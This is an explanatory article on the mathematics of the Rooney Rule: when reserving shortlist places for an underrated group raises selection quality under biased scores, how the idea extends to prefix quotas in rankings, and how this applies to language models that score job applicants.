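# Rooney Rule quotas and biased scores in candidate ranking by language models

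## The Rooney Rule and the cost of a biased score

A Rooney Rule requires an employer to consider at least one candidate from an under-represented group before filling a post. The name comes from American football's National Football League (NFL), which has imposed such a rule on its teams since 2003. Many companies later copied it. Most of the argument about the rule concerns fairness and representation, but part of it is mathematical. If the people who draw up a list of candidates underrate one group, they leave strong candidates off, and a rule that adds one of them can improve the list. Computer scientists have worked out when this happens, assuming a human hiring committee. Employers now also use language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text, for the first sort of applications, and a model may underrate a group too.

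### From football to company boards

The rule grew out of a study that civil rights attorneys commissioned in 2002. According to Bernstein on the labour-law blog OnLabor, the study concluded that black head coaches outperformed white ones on virtually every objective criterion and had better records when teams fired them. Yet two of the 21 head coaches NFL teams hired between 2000 and 2002 were black. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if teams set a higher bar for black candidates, because teams would hire fewer of them and those they hired would be unusually good.

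The league named its response after Dan Rooney, the Pittsburgh Steelers owner who chaired its diversity committee. According to the NFL's *The Rooney Rule*, the policy at first required teams with a head coaching vacancy to interview at least one minority candidate. The NFL raised the minimum for head coaches to two external minority candidates in May 2020 and began to count women in 2022. Teams must now interview at least two external candidates who are people of color or women for each head coach, general manager or coordinator vacancy, and at least one for quarterbacks coach and senior executive posts. They may interview any number of other people and hire whomever they choose.

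The rule governs whom teams interview but not whom they hire. A team can comply by interviewing two minority candidates and then hire someone else. The NFL has also used a narrow quota on hires. Before the 2022 season, it ordered every team to have at least one woman or member of an ethnic minority on its offensive coaching staff. Bernstein wrote around 2019 that US law draws the same distinction, letting employers widen the pool of candidates but not fill jobs by quota.

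People on both sides of the dispute blur this distinction. An older version of the NFL's *The Rooney Rule* gave the aim as increasing "the number of minorities hired". The league dropped that phrase after Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, threatened it with enforcement in March 2026. That month the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, told reporters he had no plans to end the rule, as the NFL reported. In May, Uthmeier issued a subpoena and wrote that the league had "capitulated on some of their discriminatory hiring quotas" (Maaddi, 2026, *Florida attorney general issues investigative subpoena to the NFL*). The league had changed only the wording on its website and still required two interviews.

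Outside football, the rule spread first among technology companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, list Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest among the adopters. They add that President Obama urged the industry to adopt it in 2015 and that Eric Holder's inquiry into Uber recommended it in 2017. Also in 2017, more than 65 law firms adopted a variant called the Mansfield Rule, which requires at least 30% of the candidates a firm considers for leadership roles to come from under-represented groups. Bernstein points out that a firm can meet this requirement with just one such lawyer in a field of three. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, report that universities adopted similar interview policies and argue that these policies have done little to change the make-up of the people hired.

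The best running count covers searches for new directors at S&P 500 companies. Fortune's *Most S&P 500 boards disclose diversity representation* (2022) reported that 39% of the companies had a Rooney-style policy in 2021 and 50% had one in 2022. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's *2024 U.S. Board Index* (2024) put the share at 56% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, and *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) reported 58% again in 2025. The share fell to 12% in 2026, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *S&P 500 Board Composition New Director Trends* (2026).

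These percentages are based on what boards report about themselves, and the counts differ. *Rooney Rule Policies for Director Searches at S&P 500 Companies* (Morrison, 2025) includes figures from the data firm DiversIQ, which found a policy at only 120 of 454 companies in 2025, down from 220 companies the year before. That is about 26%, compared with Spencer Stuart's 58%. Both counts fell, but some boards may have stopped mentioning a practice that they still follow. Meta, however, announced that it was ending its "Diverse Slate Approach" to hiring. Its memo to staff, printed in Axios' *Read* (2025), cited a shifting legal and policy landscape.

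Both sides of the debate over rules like the Rooney Rule depend on whether such rules make a list of candidates better or worse, and Kleinberg and Raghavan found it striking that nobody had posed that question mathematically. Supporters argue that bias keeps deserving people off the list. Sceptics reply that a list of only majority candidates may contain the strongest applicants despite the bias, especially where few others applied, and that the rule would then push weaker people forward.

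### Utility, score and position

Comparing lists requires a measure of their value. Suppose every applicant has a *latent utility*, the value they would bring if chosen. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this potential and suggest a scholar's lifetime citations or the revenue an executive will bring in as rough proxies. The ranker cannot observe latent utility and instead uses a *score*, an estimate of it that may be biased or noisy.

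The applicants fall into two groups. In group A, the score equals the latent utility. In group B, the score is the latent utility divided by a *bias factor* β, which is greater than 1. With β = 2, a group B applicant needs twice the latent utility of a group A applicant to get the same score. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose division partly because it roughly fits experiments on how people rate others. The model is deliberately simple, in that every group B score is lowered by the same proportion and no score contains any other error.

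A *shortlist* is an unordered set of k applicants. Without a quota, the ranker picks the k applicants with the highest scores. The value of the shortlist is the sum of their latent utilities. The model does not include interviews or a final hire.

A *ranking* also puts the applicants in order, which matters when a recruiter reads from the top and gives up somewhere down the page. *Position weights* express this. Each position j has a weight v<sub>j</sub>, the weights never increase from one position to the next, and the ranking is worth

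v<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>u<sub>3</sub> + …

where u<sub>j</sub> is the latent utility of the applicant in position j. A shortlist is the special case in which the first k weights are 1 and the rest are 0.

In these terms the basic Rooney Rule is a *reserved place*: at least one member of group B must be on the shortlist. If the highest scores already include one, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise the group A applicant with the lowest score on the list drops out, and the group B applicant with the highest score comes in. The *recovered share* says how much of the damage this repairs:

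recovered share = (utility with the quota − utility without it) / (best possible utility − utility without the quota)

It is 1 when the quota undoes the whole loss, 0 when it makes no difference and negative when it makes things worse.

### Eight candidates for four places

Suppose an employer will shortlist four of eight applicants, who are split evenly between two groups. Each group B applicant's score is 0.3 times their latent utility, so β is about 3.33.

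| Group | Latent utility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 2.7 |
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2.1 |
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 |

The best four applicants are worth 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34. By score, though, the top four are the whole of group A, because even its weakest member, at 3, finishes ahead of the best of group B, at 2.7. That shortlist is worth 27, so the bias costs the employer 7. Reserving places for group B gives the following:

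| Reserved places | Latent utilities on the shortlist | Total | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6, 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 9 | 33 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 9, 7 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 10, 9, 7, 5 | 31 | 4/7 |
| 4 | 9, 7, 5, 2 | 23 | −4/7 |

The first reserved place brings most of the improvement by replacing the worst choice on the list, a 3, with a 9. The second completes the correction by replacing a 6 with a 7. A third makes the selection worse by replacing an 8 with a 5.

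The first exchange replaces a candidate scored 3 with one scored 2.7, so the shortlist's total score drops from 27 to 26.7. Anyone who trusted the scores would conclude that the rule had slightly lowered the shortlist's quality, when it had raised it by 6.

The loss also rises in steps as the bias grows. As long as β is below 7/6, the right four applicants make the list. Between 7/6 and 3, the applicant worth 7 loses a place to the one worth 6, but the applicant worth 9 still gets on, so the loss is only 1 and a single reserved place changes nothing. Once β passes 3, no one from group B makes the list, and the loss is 7 however large β becomes. The numbers in the example also happen to suit the rule. If the best applicant in group B had been worth 2, the reserved place would have lowered the total value of the list by 1. In general, whether a gain is likely depends on the size of the bias,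 the number of group B applicants and the spread of talent.

The rule can put the right people on a shortlist and still leave them in slightly the wrong order. Suppose the four positions have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the ranker orders the chosen applicants by score. The ideal ranking is then worth 24.8 and the biased one 21.2. With two reserved places, the right four people are on the list, but the applicant worth 9 is third, below the one worth 8, so the total is 24.6.

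### When a language model does the scoring

There are three common ways to rank applicants with a language model. The simplest is to score each applicant separately. The employer's software sends the model the job description and one application, asks for a score, say from 1 to 100, repeats this for every applicant and sorts the results. This takes only one model call per applicant, but models tend to return round numbers, so ties are common.

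In the second method, the model receives two applications at a time and picks the stronger, and the software ranks applicants by how many comparisons they win. Eight applicants make 28 pairs. Because the answer can depend on which application comes first in the prompt, a careful user runs each pair in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of applicants. The third method puts all the applications into one prompt and asks for a full ranking. This takes only one request, but a large pool may not fit into one prompt, and an applicant's position in the input can affect their position in the ranking.

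Only the first method produces a score that one could divide by β. In the other two, the bias would make members of group B lose comparisons or drop places. This difference matters less for a quota, because to fill a reserved place the employer needs to know only who belongs to group B and which of them ranks highest. If the markdown in the eight-candidate example carried over unchanged to pairwise comparisons, every member of group A would beat every member of group B, and the order would be 10, 8, 6, 3, 9, 7, 5, 2, the same as sorting by score.

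Does the Rooney Rule still work when the scorer is a trained model instead of a committee with unconscious bias? Kleinberg and Raghavan justify the rule by saying that committees are "either unwilling or unable" to correct for their own bias. A committee whose members don't notice that they are marking people down cannot add the missing points back, and it cannot forget the names and reread five hundred applications. Reserving a place avoids this problem because nobody has to measure the bias or even admit to it. In the example, one reserved place yields 33 whether β is 4 or 40.

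An employer that uses a model has other options. It can run a *name-swap audit*, submitting the same application under two names that signal different groups, and repeat this over thousands of applications to estimate the markdown. It can also remove the names, reword the instructions or retrain the model, and score the whole pool again. If the audit showed that group B's scores were 0.3 times what they should be, dividing those scores by 0.3 would restore the ideal shortlist of 34, in the ideal order, without a quota. The original argument for the rule, that the bias can't be corrected directly, is therefore weaker for a model than for a committee.

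The rule also relies on the scores ranking group B's members correctly among themselves, which a model's scores may not do. Dividing all their scores by the same number keeps them in the right order. A bias is *order-preserving* if it never swaps two people within a group, though it may shift the whole group. The reserved place in the example went to the applicant worth 9 because hers was still the highest of the four marked-down scores. A model picks up its errors from data and training, and nothing guarantees that they affect everyone in a group equally. If its scores put the group B applicant worth 2 ahead of the other three, the reserved place would replace an applicant worth 3 with one worth 2, and the shortlist would be worth 26, less than with no rule.

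## The Kleinberg-Raghavan model: when one reserved place raises quality

In the eight-candidate example, the reserved place raised the quality of the shortlist because the best applicant in group B was worth 9 and the weakest on the shortlist was worth 3. An employer deciding whether to adopt a Rooney Rule doesn't know these values, because it must decide before anyone applies, and the rule then covers every pool of applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore ask whether the rule raises or lowers the quality of a shortlist on average, given the size of the bias, the relative size of the two groups, the spread of talent and the number of places.

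### The set-up

There are n applicants from group A and αn from group B, where the size ratio α is at most 1. Everyone's latent utility is an independent draw from the same distribution, a *power law*, in which a few people are worth far more than the rest:

Pr(utility ≥ t) = t<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>, for t ≥ 1

The positive parameter δ controls how rare outstanding applicants are. With δ = 1, one applicant in 100 is worth 10 or more, and one in 10,000 is worth 100 or more. With δ = 2, those figures become one in 1,000 and one in a million. As before, the scorer divides group B's utilities by β and shortlists the k highest scores. The results hold for a large pool and a short list, but even with only 50 applicants in group A, the error is around 1%.

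Kleinberg and Raghavan chose a power law because the output of scientists, authors and performers tends to follow one approximately, and they expect δ to be small. Citation counts give a rough check. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts the exponent for citations to scientific papers at 3.04. His exponent describes the density of the distribution, which falls off one power faster than the probability above, so it corresponds to a δ of about 1. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested for power laws in citations to 2.2 million articles and rejected them in 13 of 27 fields. In the other 14, his exponents run from about 3.2 to 4.7, which puts δ between 1.2 and 2.7, and the power law usually covers less than 1% of the papers in a field. Both studies counted citations to papers, whereas δ in the model describes the value of people. δ =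 1 is therefore a reasonable value for calculations, but nobody has measured δ for job applicants.

### What a rejection reveals

When the rule changes a shortlist, it replaces the k-th best applicant in group A, whose utility is Y, with the best applicant in group B, whose utility is X. The change in quality is X − Y.

The rule changes the shortlist only when the best applicant in group B, whose quality X is scored as X/β, falls below the k-th best in group A, whose quality is Y. In those cases, X is less than βY. An exceptional applicant from group B would have made the list despite the markdown, so the people the rule brings in are worse, on average, than the best of group B in general. The rule raises quality only if they are still better, on average, than the people they replace. Comparing the average best applicant in group B with the average k-th best in group A would therefore overrate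 the rule.

Without bias, a rejected X is always below Y, so every change the rule makes lowers quality. With bias, the scorer also rejects X when it lies between Y and βY, even though X is the better candidate. The rule raises quality when X is in that range, which widens as β grows, and lowers quality when X is below Y.

### When the scorer puts all of group A first

The calculation is easiest when the bias is so large that every member of group A outranks every member of group B. A rejection then gives no information about X, so plain averages are enough. The example here uses a shortlist of two.

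In a pool of n people, the utility that about one person reaches is the t for which t<sup>−(1+δ)</sup> = 1/n, which is n<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>. The expected utility of the best of n grows in proportion to this. Call it z\*. Group B has αn members, so its best is worth α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>z\* on average. The second-best member of group A is worth δ/(1+δ) times z\*, which is a standard property of power laws. The two shortlists are then worth

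without the rule: z\* + [δ/(1+δ)]z\*

with the rule: z\* + α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>z\*

The best member of group A is on both lists and cancels out. The rule raises expected quality exactly when

α > (δ/(1+δ))<sup>1+δ</sup>

For δ = 1, group B must be more than a quarter the size of group A for the rule to raise expected quality. If group A has 100 applicants, its best is worth about 17.7 on average and its second-best about 8.9. If group B has 25 applicants, its best is also worth about 8.9 on average, so the rule makes no difference to the expected total. If group B has 50, its best is worth about 12.5 on average, and the rule raises the expected total from 26.6 to 30.3.

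The required size falls as the tail gets heavier. It is 19% of group A for δ = 0.5 and 7% for δ = 0.1, and for any α above zero, some δ is small enough to satisfy the condition. Reserving one of two places for a group can therefore raise quality even when that group is a very small share of the applicants.

Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that this looks wrong. If group B is less than half the size of group A, and group A is split at random into two halves, each half is bigger than group B. The best person in each half is therefore worth more, on average, than the best person in group B, so shortlisting the best of each half ought to beat any list with a group B applicant on it.

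The argument fails because the rule keeps the better of the two winners instead of dropping one at random. Suppose again that group A has 100 members and group B has 40, with δ = 1. The best of each half of group A is worth 12.5 on average, and the best of group B is worth 11.2. The better of the two winners is the best of all 100 and is worth 17.7 on average. The two winners' values sum to 25.1 on average, so the weaker one averages only 7.3, less than the best of group B. The best of group B also beats the second-best of group A, who averages 8.9. That is a little more than the weaker winner's average because the top two members of group A sometimes land in the same half. With a heavy tail, the best member of a large group is worth much more on average than the second-best, so the second-best can be worth less than the best member of a smaller group.

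### The full condition

For a bias of ordinary size, start with how many people from each group reach a high score. The share of group A with a score of at least t is t<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>. A member of group B needs a utility of βt to get the same score, so group B's share is smaller by a factor of β<sup>1+δ</sup>. Allowing for the sizes of the groups, for every member of group A above a given score there are

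c = α/β<sup>1+δ</sup>

members of group B. With equal groups, δ = 1 and β = 2, c is a quarter. Halving the scores of group B leaves it with as many people near the top as if three-quarters of its members had stayed at home.

Each place near the top then goes to group A with probability 1/(1+c), so all k places on the shortlist go to group A with probability (1+c)<sup>−k</sup>. The rule can change the shortlist only in that case. For c = 1/4 and two places, the probability is 64%.

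For two places, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule raises expected quality if and only if φ<sub>2</sub> is greater than 1, where

φ<sub>2</sub> = (α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> × S<sub>B</sub>) / ([δ/(1+δ)] × S<sub>A</sub>)

S<sub>B</sub> = 1 − (1 + 1/c)<sup>−δ/(1+δ)</sup> × [1 + (δ/(1+δ))/(1+c)]

S<sub>A</sub> = (1+c)<sup>−1−δ/(1+δ)</sup>

φ<sub>2</sub> is the average utility of the person who comes in divided by the average utility of the person who goes out, counting only the cases in which the rule changes the list. Without S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> it would be the comparison from the infinite-bias case, the best of group B against the second-best of group A. S<sub>B</sub> is the part of the first person's expected utility that comes from cases where the scorer passes her over, and S<sub>A</sub> is the same part for the second person. For equal groups with δ = 1 and β = 2, S<sub>B</sub>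 is 0.37 and S<sub>A</sub> is 0.72. Nearly two-thirds of the expected value of group B's best applicant lies in cases where she is so good that she gets in unaided. The plain averages favour her by two to one, but what is left after this correction is a φ<sub>2</sub> of 2 × 0.37/0.72, or about 1.05.

φ<sub>2</sub> always rises with β, so for given α and δ there is at most one threshold, above which the rule helps and below which it hurts. For equal groups and δ = 1 the threshold is near 1.85.

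A second theorem gives the chance that a change is for the better. The best of group B is truly worse than the k-th best of group A with probability (1+α)<sup>−k</sup>, and the scorer ranks her lower with probability (1+c)<sup>−k</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a rejection was right, so

Pr(improvement, given a change) = 1 − [(1+c)/(1+α)]<sup>k</sup>

The same approximations give the recovered share, calculated here from expected values. The table is for equal groups, δ = 1 and two places.

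| β | Rule changes the list | Change is an improvement | φ<sub>2</sub> | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 27% | 9% | 0.68 | −96 |
| 1.5 | 48% | 48% | 0.88 | −0.84 |
| 1.85 | 60% | 58% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 61% | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 81% | 69% | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 98% | 75% | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| infinite | 100% | 75% | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The −96 is less alarming than it looks, because a bias of 1.05 removes only 0.03% of the ideal shortlist's value and leaves almost nothing to recover. The rule lowers the total by 2.8%. It is still a poor remedy for a slight bias, since the scorer's mistakes are then near-ties and the reserved place mostly overturns correct decisions. At β = 1.5 the rule nearly doubles the loss. Even at β = 2, where it helps, it recovers only about a seventh of the loss from bias.

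Between β = 1.55 and β = 1.85, the rule improves the list more often than it worsens it but lowers average quality, because the average loss is larger than the average gain. Since X is below βY, a gain can never exceed (β − 1)Y, which at β = 1.7 is 70% of the displaced person's value, while a loss can be close to that person's full value.

Under infinite bias the gain has no upper limit, and the mismatch between the average and the odds is reversed. If δ = 1 and group B is 30% the size of group A, the rule raises quality on average but worsens the list about 59% of the time, because a few very large gains outweigh many small losses. An employer that fills one post a year might reasonably care about the odds as well as the average.

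### Small groups and the spread of talent

The threshold of 1.85 assumes that the two groups are equally large. With δ = 1, it rises to about 2.9 when group B is half the size of group A and to about 8.9 when group B is 30% of the size. When group B is a quarter of the size or smaller, no bias is large enough for the rule to help with two places. This supports the sceptics' worry about fields where few members of the group apply.

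The effect of δ depends on the relative sizes of the groups. For equal groups, a thinner tail (a larger δ) lowers the threshold, from about 2.3 at δ = 0.5 to 1.85 at δ = 1 and 1.5 at δ = 2. Over Brzezinski's range for citations, the threshold lies between roughly 1.7 and 1.4. For a smaller group, the rule can help at an intermediate δ but hurt at lower and higher values. With α = 0.3 and β = 10, for example, φ<sub>2</sub> is 0.98 at δ = 0.5, 1.01 at δ = 1 and 0.99 at δ = 3.

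Changing δ has opposing effects on the case for a reserved place. When δ is small, coming second is worth much less than coming first, which favours a reserved place. But applicants are then so far apart that dividing a score by 10 often leaves the order unchanged, and the members of group B most worth a place already have one. When δ is large, the same division pushes almost everyone in group B off the list, so a rejection is weak evidence of an applicant's quality. But the top applicants are then so close together that group size matters most, and the second-best of a large group beats the best of a small one. In the limit of large δ, even infinite bias justifies the rule only if α exceeds 1/e, or about 37%.

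This also qualifies the earlier finding that a tiny group can deserve a place if δ is small enough. That holds when the bias is infinite. For a fixed, finite β, making the tail heavier eventually weakens the case for the rule.

### Longer shortlists

Adding places makes the rule less likely to change the list, since someone from group B is more likely to be on it already, but it is not obvious whether the remaining changes are better or worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the condition to any k that is small relative to the pool and prove that φ<sub>k</sub> rises with k, so if the rule helps with a given number of places, it also helps with one more.

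With equal groups, δ = 1 and β = 1.5, φ is 0.88 for two places, 1.03 for three and 1.11 for four. The threshold for β drops from 1.85 to about 1.45 and then to 1.30. The last place on a longer list goes to a weaker person, so giving it up loses less quality. If the best of group A is worth 1 on average, the second is worth 0.5, the third 0.375 and the fourth about 0.31. Group B can also be smaller when the list is longer. Under infinite bias, it needs to be 25% of the size of group A for the rule to raise quality with two places, 14% with three and just under 10% with four.

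So the rule is weakest when the shortlist is shortest, and a recruiter who asks software for ten names out of several hundred is better placed to benefit from it than one who interviews two finalists. One reserved place out of ten may still be too few. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) define an ℓ-th order Rooney Rule, which reserves ℓ places, in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, and quotas on whole rankings extend the idea further.

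### Utilities with a ceiling

In some jobs, there is a limit to how well anyone can perform. A hospital pharmacist who never makes a mistake is worth more than one who makes a few, but not a hundred times more. Kleinberg and Raghavan also study distributions with a maximum, where their result is much more favorable to the rule. For equal groups and two places, the rule raises expected quality when the pool is large enough, regardless of the exact form of the bias, as long as scores in group B always stay at least some fixed distance below the maximum.

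In a large pool, the best people in both groups are close to the maximum, so even a small reduction in group B's scores keeps everyone in that group off the list, just as infinite bias would. The best person in one group is also better, on average, than the second-best person in an equally large group.

The gain may be tiny, though. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n people is worth n/(n+1) on average and the second-best (n−1)/(n+1), a difference of 1/(n+1). With 50 applicants in each group, the reserved place adds about 0.02 to a list worth nearly 2. Under infinite bias, the same even spread also requires group B to be at least about half the size of group A for the rule to help, a stricter condition than under any power law. So when utilities have a ceiling and the groups are similar in size, the rule is a safe choice but makes little difference. Under a power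 law, it can make a larger difference, and whether it helps depends on β.

### Estimating the bias

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) suggests that real bias can be as large as 1.85. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite it to support their choice of a bias that divides scores. Wennerås and Wold obtained the reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995 and compared them with each applicant's publications, weighted by the prestige of the journals. A woman needed 64 more "impact points" than a man to get the same score for competence. The average applicant had 40, so she had to be about 2.5 times as productive as an average man.

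That would be comfortably above the threshold for groups of similar size. But Wennerås and Wold fitted a fixed handicap, so the factor of 2.5 applies only at the average. To match a man with 20 points, a woman needed 84, or 4.2 times as many. To match a man with 200, she needed 264, or 1.3 times as many. Shortlists come from the top of the pool, where the factor is smallest. If quality follows a power law, the best applicants in a large enough pool are so far ahead that a fixed deduction hardly affects their order, and the rule has little bias to correct. If quality has a ceiling, the same deduction would be enough for the rule to raise the quality of the shortlist.

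The estimate itself is also in doubt. In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström reproduced the calculation from the council's archives, but the gender effect largely disappeared when he allowed for differences between committees and research fields. He adds that the estimate depends on how one models the evaluations, and that his result doesn't show they are free of bias.

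An employer could instead estimate β from its own past choices. Suppose it has made one choice a year for m years and picked someone from group B in N of them. In the model, the top score belongs to group B with probability c/(1+c). The most likely value of β is the one at which the expected number of group B choices equals the actual number. If α has stayed the same throughout, that is

β̂ = [α(m/N − 1)]<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>

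If α has varied, the employer adds up the yearly probabilities and solves for β numerically. With groups of equal size, δ = 1 and four choices out of 20 from group B, β̂ is 2. If group B were a quarter the size of group A, an unbiased scorer would produce the same four out of 20, so β̂ would be 1.

Such an estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the employer should adopt the rule. Five choices from group B instead of four would lower the estimate of β across the 1.85 threshold, to 1.73. If the true β were 2, chance alone would produce five or more such choices in 37% of such histories. The estimate also depends on δ, which the employer has to assume. Four choices out of 20 imply a β of 2.5 if δ is 0.5 and 1.6 if δ is 2.

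How well the chosen people perform is an even less reliable guide. If black head coaches in the NFL outperformed white ones because they faced a higher bar, the size of their advantage would not reliably show how high the bar was. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which a higher bar lowers the average quality of the people hired. Two university departments each interview one person from each group every year, and every candidate is equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. One department hires the group B candidate only if she is more than twice as good as the other candidate, and its group B hires average 10. The other department requires her to be more than three times as good, and its group B hires average 9. The average is lower because the stricter bar rules out hiring a 13 over a 5, which was one of the best hires.

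A full set of scores holds more information than a list of winners. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) describes a way to estimate the bias factor from such scores. The method starts with the distribution of true values, divides the values by a trial factor, adds a constant shift, and searches for the factor and shift that best match the observed scores. The shift would capture a fixed handicap like the Swedish one. But employers rarely have the distribution of true values that the method needs. For language models, name-swap audits measure the markdown more directly.

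### What the result assumes

Every threshold above assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of latent utility. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend this as the first case to understand, and they argue that real differences between groups often appear small compared with the effects of bias. If group B's latent utilities really were half as large, an accurate scorer would produce the same scores that the model attributes to a bias of 2. The estimate from past choices would also be 2, and every change the rule made to the selection would lower its total utility. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence beyond scores and choices, such as later performance or an audit that holds the application fixed.

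The model also leaves out the random error in real scores, which can justify a quota even when nobody is biased. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study a scorer that is right on average about both groups but less precise about one of them. When it selects fewer than half the applicants, the group with the noisier scores gets too many places, because random error gives some of its ordinary members top scores. In their model, equalizing the two groups' selection rates always raises expected quality if the selection has a single stage.

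In Emelianov and colleagues' model, the group that the scorer scores precisely needs protection. If a scorer has seen few people like those in group B and scores them less accurately, noise alone would put too many of them on the list, while bias would put too few. Emelianov and colleagues don't claim that their result holds when both are present.

The Kleinberg-Raghavan model also keeps the bias constant, though people may learn. In the model of Celis and colleagues, a panel revises its bias after seeing how good its choices turn out to be. A panel that never picks anyone from group B gets no such evidence about that group. With ℓ places reserved on a shortlist of k, the bias shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/(k − ℓ + 1). Without the rule, the rate is roughly 1/n, which is far slower in a large pool of n candidates. In an online experiment with coloured tiles for candidates, participants under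 the rule went on to choose more tiles of the undervalued colour than it required, with little loss of value. A rule that lowers quality in the first year might therefore make up for the loss later. A language model whose developers never feed the outcomes back to it would not improve in this way.

Finally, the employer has to know who belongs to group B and that the scorer underrates them. Reserving a place for a group the scorer favours does limited harm, because that group usually has a member on the shortlist already. If the scorer doubled group B's utilities instead of halving them, with equal groups and δ = 1, the reserved place would change only 4% of two-person lists. But each change would make the list worse, and the rule would not help the applicants the scorer underrated.

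## Extending the rule from a shortlist to a ranking

A reserved place affects who gets onto a list but not where they appear on it. In the eight-candidate example, two reserved places put the right four people on the list but in slightly the wrong order. If the employer interviews all four, the order hardly matters. But if software ranks several hundred people for a recruiter who stops partway down, a place reserved near the bottom gives a candidate almost no help.

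Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the Kleinberg-Raghavan model to rankings and looked for quotas that restore the ranking an unbiased ranker would produce. Under the simplest quota they found, group B's share of the places down to any point in the list matches its share of the applicants. An employer can use this quota without estimating the bias.

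### Quotas on every prefix

The biased scores and the position weights work as before. A common weight for position j is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(j + 1), which search-engine researchers use in a measure called discounted cumulative gain. The first four weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, and the hundredth is 0.15.

The first k positions of a ranking are called a *prefix*. Celis and colleagues study rules that set a minimum number of group B applicants for every prefix. The basic Rooney Rule is the case where the minimum is one for the whole list and zero for every shorter prefix. A prefix quota with share q requires at least qk group B applicants in the first k positions.

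Among the rankings that meet the minimums, the ranker picks the one with the highest total score, weighted by position. It still has no access to latent utility, so it maximizes the biased score instead. The quotas work if they rule out enough bad rankings that the highest-scoring one left also has high latent utility.

The model also allows for overlapping groups. If a candidate belongs to two groups that the scorer marks down, the scorer divides her utility by both groups' factors.

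### Filling the list from the top

With two groups, the best-scoring ranking that meets the quota is easy to find. The ranker fills positions from the top down, taking the highest-scoring remaining applicant from either group unless that would leave group B below its minimum. In that case, it takes group B's highest-scoring remaining member.

Here are the first four positions in the eight-candidate example with q = 1/2, rounding each minimum down to a whole number:

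| Position | Minimum from group B so far | Best remaining score in A | Best remaining score in B | Choice (latent utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.7 | A (10) |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2.7 | B (9) |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.1 | A (8) |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.1 | B (7) |

Continuing down the list gives 6, 5, 3 and 2, so all eight candidates are in their true order. With the logarithmic weights, the first four positions are worth 22.7, the best possible, compared with 19.3 without a quota. Reserving two places without a rule about position would give 22.6, only slightly less in this example because the only remaining error is one swap between neighbours.

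Rounding matters in a short list. Half of one position is 0.5, and rounding up would force the ranker to put a group B candidate first. The order would then be 9, 10, 7, 8, worth 22.3.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn built prefix quotas for men and women into Recruiter, its search tool for employers. Each gender's target is its share of the people who meet the recruiter's search criteria, and LinkedIn rounds the resulting minimums down. The algorithm fills the list from the top as above, but it also sets a maximum for each gender, which it rounds up.

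In 2018, LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving a random half of them the re-ranked lists. The share of searches whose results met the minimums rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered favourably didn't change significantly. So a prefix quota is practical on a very large scale, and it didn't deter recruiters. It's harder to tell whether it improved the lists, since a favourable reply is only a distant proxy for how well someone would do the job. If LinkedIn's scores had badly underrated women, one might have expected some improvement, but these measures could easily have missed it.

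More groups make the problem harder. Geyik and colleagues prove that their simple algorithm always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more because several minimums may rise at the same position. They also give a slower method that always works. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2018) shows that when candidates can each belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies a set of upper limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

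Ties cause a related difficulty, and language models that score out of 100 produce many of them. Cai (2026) points out in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* that the way a ranker breaks ties can change how many people from each group make the list. With one group and one quota, the ranker can break ties in favour of the group that is short, but with many protected groups, deciding whether any way of breaking the ties meets every quota is also NP-hard.

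### Minimums that restore the best ranking

Celis and colleagues prove that for any set of applicants, some table of minimums restores the full value of the ideal ranking, however large the bias. The minimums are the numbers of group B members in the ideal ranking's first position, first two positions, first three and so on. In the eight-candidate example they are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, the same minimums that q = 1/2 gives after rounding down.

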